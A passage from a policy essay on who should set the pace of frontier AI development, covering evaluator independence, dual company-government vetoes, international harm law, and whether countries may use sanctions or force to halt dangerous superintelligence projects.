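Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks Amodei shouldn't be the one to decide (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). He grants that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he could revise them whenever they hindered the company. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. Without that government power, he argues, evaluators who earn a fifth of what their neighbours do will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking. He expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose Enron's fraud.

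Karpf's charge in September that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is less fair now that Amodei has asked Congress for compulsory audits and a legal speed limit. Voluntary promises are still a problem, though. In November METR, the organisation that evaluates Anthropic, published the useful finding that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, but METR can't order Anthropic to slow down.

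Customers could also put pressure on companies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends that hospitals, insurers and investors ask who checked a system, who could have stopped it and who is responsible for the outcome. Caution becomes profitable if they refuse to deal with companies that can't answer. Otherwise, a careful company spends money on caution without any return, and only the law can make its competitors take the same care. Customers are also better able to judge whether a product works for them than whether the next model might endanger people who never buy it.

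A government has a better claim than a company to set the pace of AI development, because it can make rules for every company in the country and, in a democracy, voters can remove it. But its permission to launch a system shouldn't oblige anyone to do so. Trump's refusal to slow AI development doesn't prevent Anthropic from slowing its own, and a company should hold back a system it believes is unsafe whatever the president thinks. It also shouldn't launch a system that a government has prohibited, even if it believes the system is safe.

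Requiring both the company and the government to approve a launch gives each a veto. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system, both will approve it only 1% of the time. If each also has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe system, at least one will reject it 19% of the time. If that system could cure diseases, people would die because of the delay. But the company could gather more evidence and apply again, whereas nobody could reverse a launch that killed everyone.

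National rules still give people abroad no say. Bostrom and colleagues point out that deferring to national laws shifts the unilateralist's curse from individual actors to countries, since the country with the most favorable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. An international body could avoid this, but none has the authority to license superintelligence.

### The duty not to harm other countries

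International law gives governments some responsibility for people beyond their borders. In the early twentieth century, a smelter at Trail in British Columbia sent sulphurous fumes into Washington State, where they damaged crops and trees. A tribunal ruled in 1941 that no country may allow people to use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice recognised a broader duty to respect other countries' environments.

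The duty requires governments to take reasonable precautions, including against harm from private companies, but not to guarantee that no harm will occur. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that advises the United Nations, drafted rules applying this duty to hazardous activities. The rules cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of lesser harm, so they fit superintelligence well. They say a government should assess the risk, require prior authorisation for the activity, and notify and consult the countries it might affect, which for superintelligence would be every country.

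The duty has serious limits. The draft rules never became a treaty, and they cover only harm from an activity's physical consequences, so lawyers could dispute whether they apply to software. If consultations fail, the country responsible may go ahead after taking the others' interests into account. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so other countries would struggle to bring a case against either. The Trail tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, and after an extinction nobody would be left to present it. Other governments could still use the duty to demand information and precautions before a launch.

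### May a country force others to stop?

If the law can't stop a dangerous project, other countries might try to. Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and use sanctions where that failed. They think a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could suppress any development that remained. A draft treaty quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) would oblige its members to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" against development in countries that hadn't joined. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre and to run some risk of nuclear war.

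Enforcing a pause in these ways also imposes risks on people who haven't consented to them, as building superintelligence does. Sanctions can impoverish people who have no influence over their government. Sabotaging a data centre could cut off a hospital that depends on it, and the country under attack might mistake the sabotage for the start of a war. A bombing might start a war, and the effects could reach countries outside the dispute.

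The best justification for such measures is defence of others. A witness may use force against a man playing Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, and someone about to launch a dangerous superintelligence imposes a similar risk on everybody. But the witness can see the revolver, and tackling the man endangers hardly anyone else, whereas the danger from a superintelligence is harder to verify and using force to stop its launch could endanger many more people.

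Suppose a project has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, and bombing it would lower the chance to 7%. That would save 240 million lives in expectation. If the attack had a 5% chance of starting a war that killed two billion people, it would also kill 100 million people in expectation. If the project's real risk were only 1%, and bombing reduced it by the same proportion, the attack would save 24 million and still kill 100 million. Whether the attack is defensible therefore depends on an estimate of the project's risk, about which experts disagree enormously. The attackers would also kill people who had done nothing to create the danger, so a small advantage in expected lives wouldn't be enough to justify the attack.

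The unilateralist's curse also applies to governments that want to stop AI. If five countries could bomb a harmless project, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it deadly, the chance that at least one would attack would again be 41%. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor to prevent Saddam Hussein from building nuclear weapons, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the bombing led Iraq to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme, which it hadn't had before.

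Force could be justified only if the evidence convinced countries with no stake in the race, if offers and sanctions had failed, and if the danger was much greater than the danger of war. The country using force would also have to obey the limits it was enforcing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a racing country as having two priorities, slowing its competitors and not slowing itself. A country that sabotages its rivals' data centres while training its own models is therefore racing, and can't claim to be defending others.

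A treaty makes enforcement much easier to justify against countries that signed it, because they agreed to the inspections and penalties. It can't bind a country that didn't sign, but a broad treaty still helps justify enforcement against that country, since many governments would have examined the evidence and accepted the same restrictions themselves. A treaty run by the United States and China alone would be less reassuring, because both might gain from keeping everyone else behind.

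Even a broad treaty wouldn't make it legal to attack a country that refused to join. Apart from self-defence against an armed attack, the UN Charter allows force only with the Security Council's approval, which any of the five permanent members can veto. The council could therefore authorise force against a small country's project, but never against one belonging to the United States or China, which are both permanent members. Refusing to sell chips to a holdout doesn't need the council's approval, and it endangers far fewer people than bombing.
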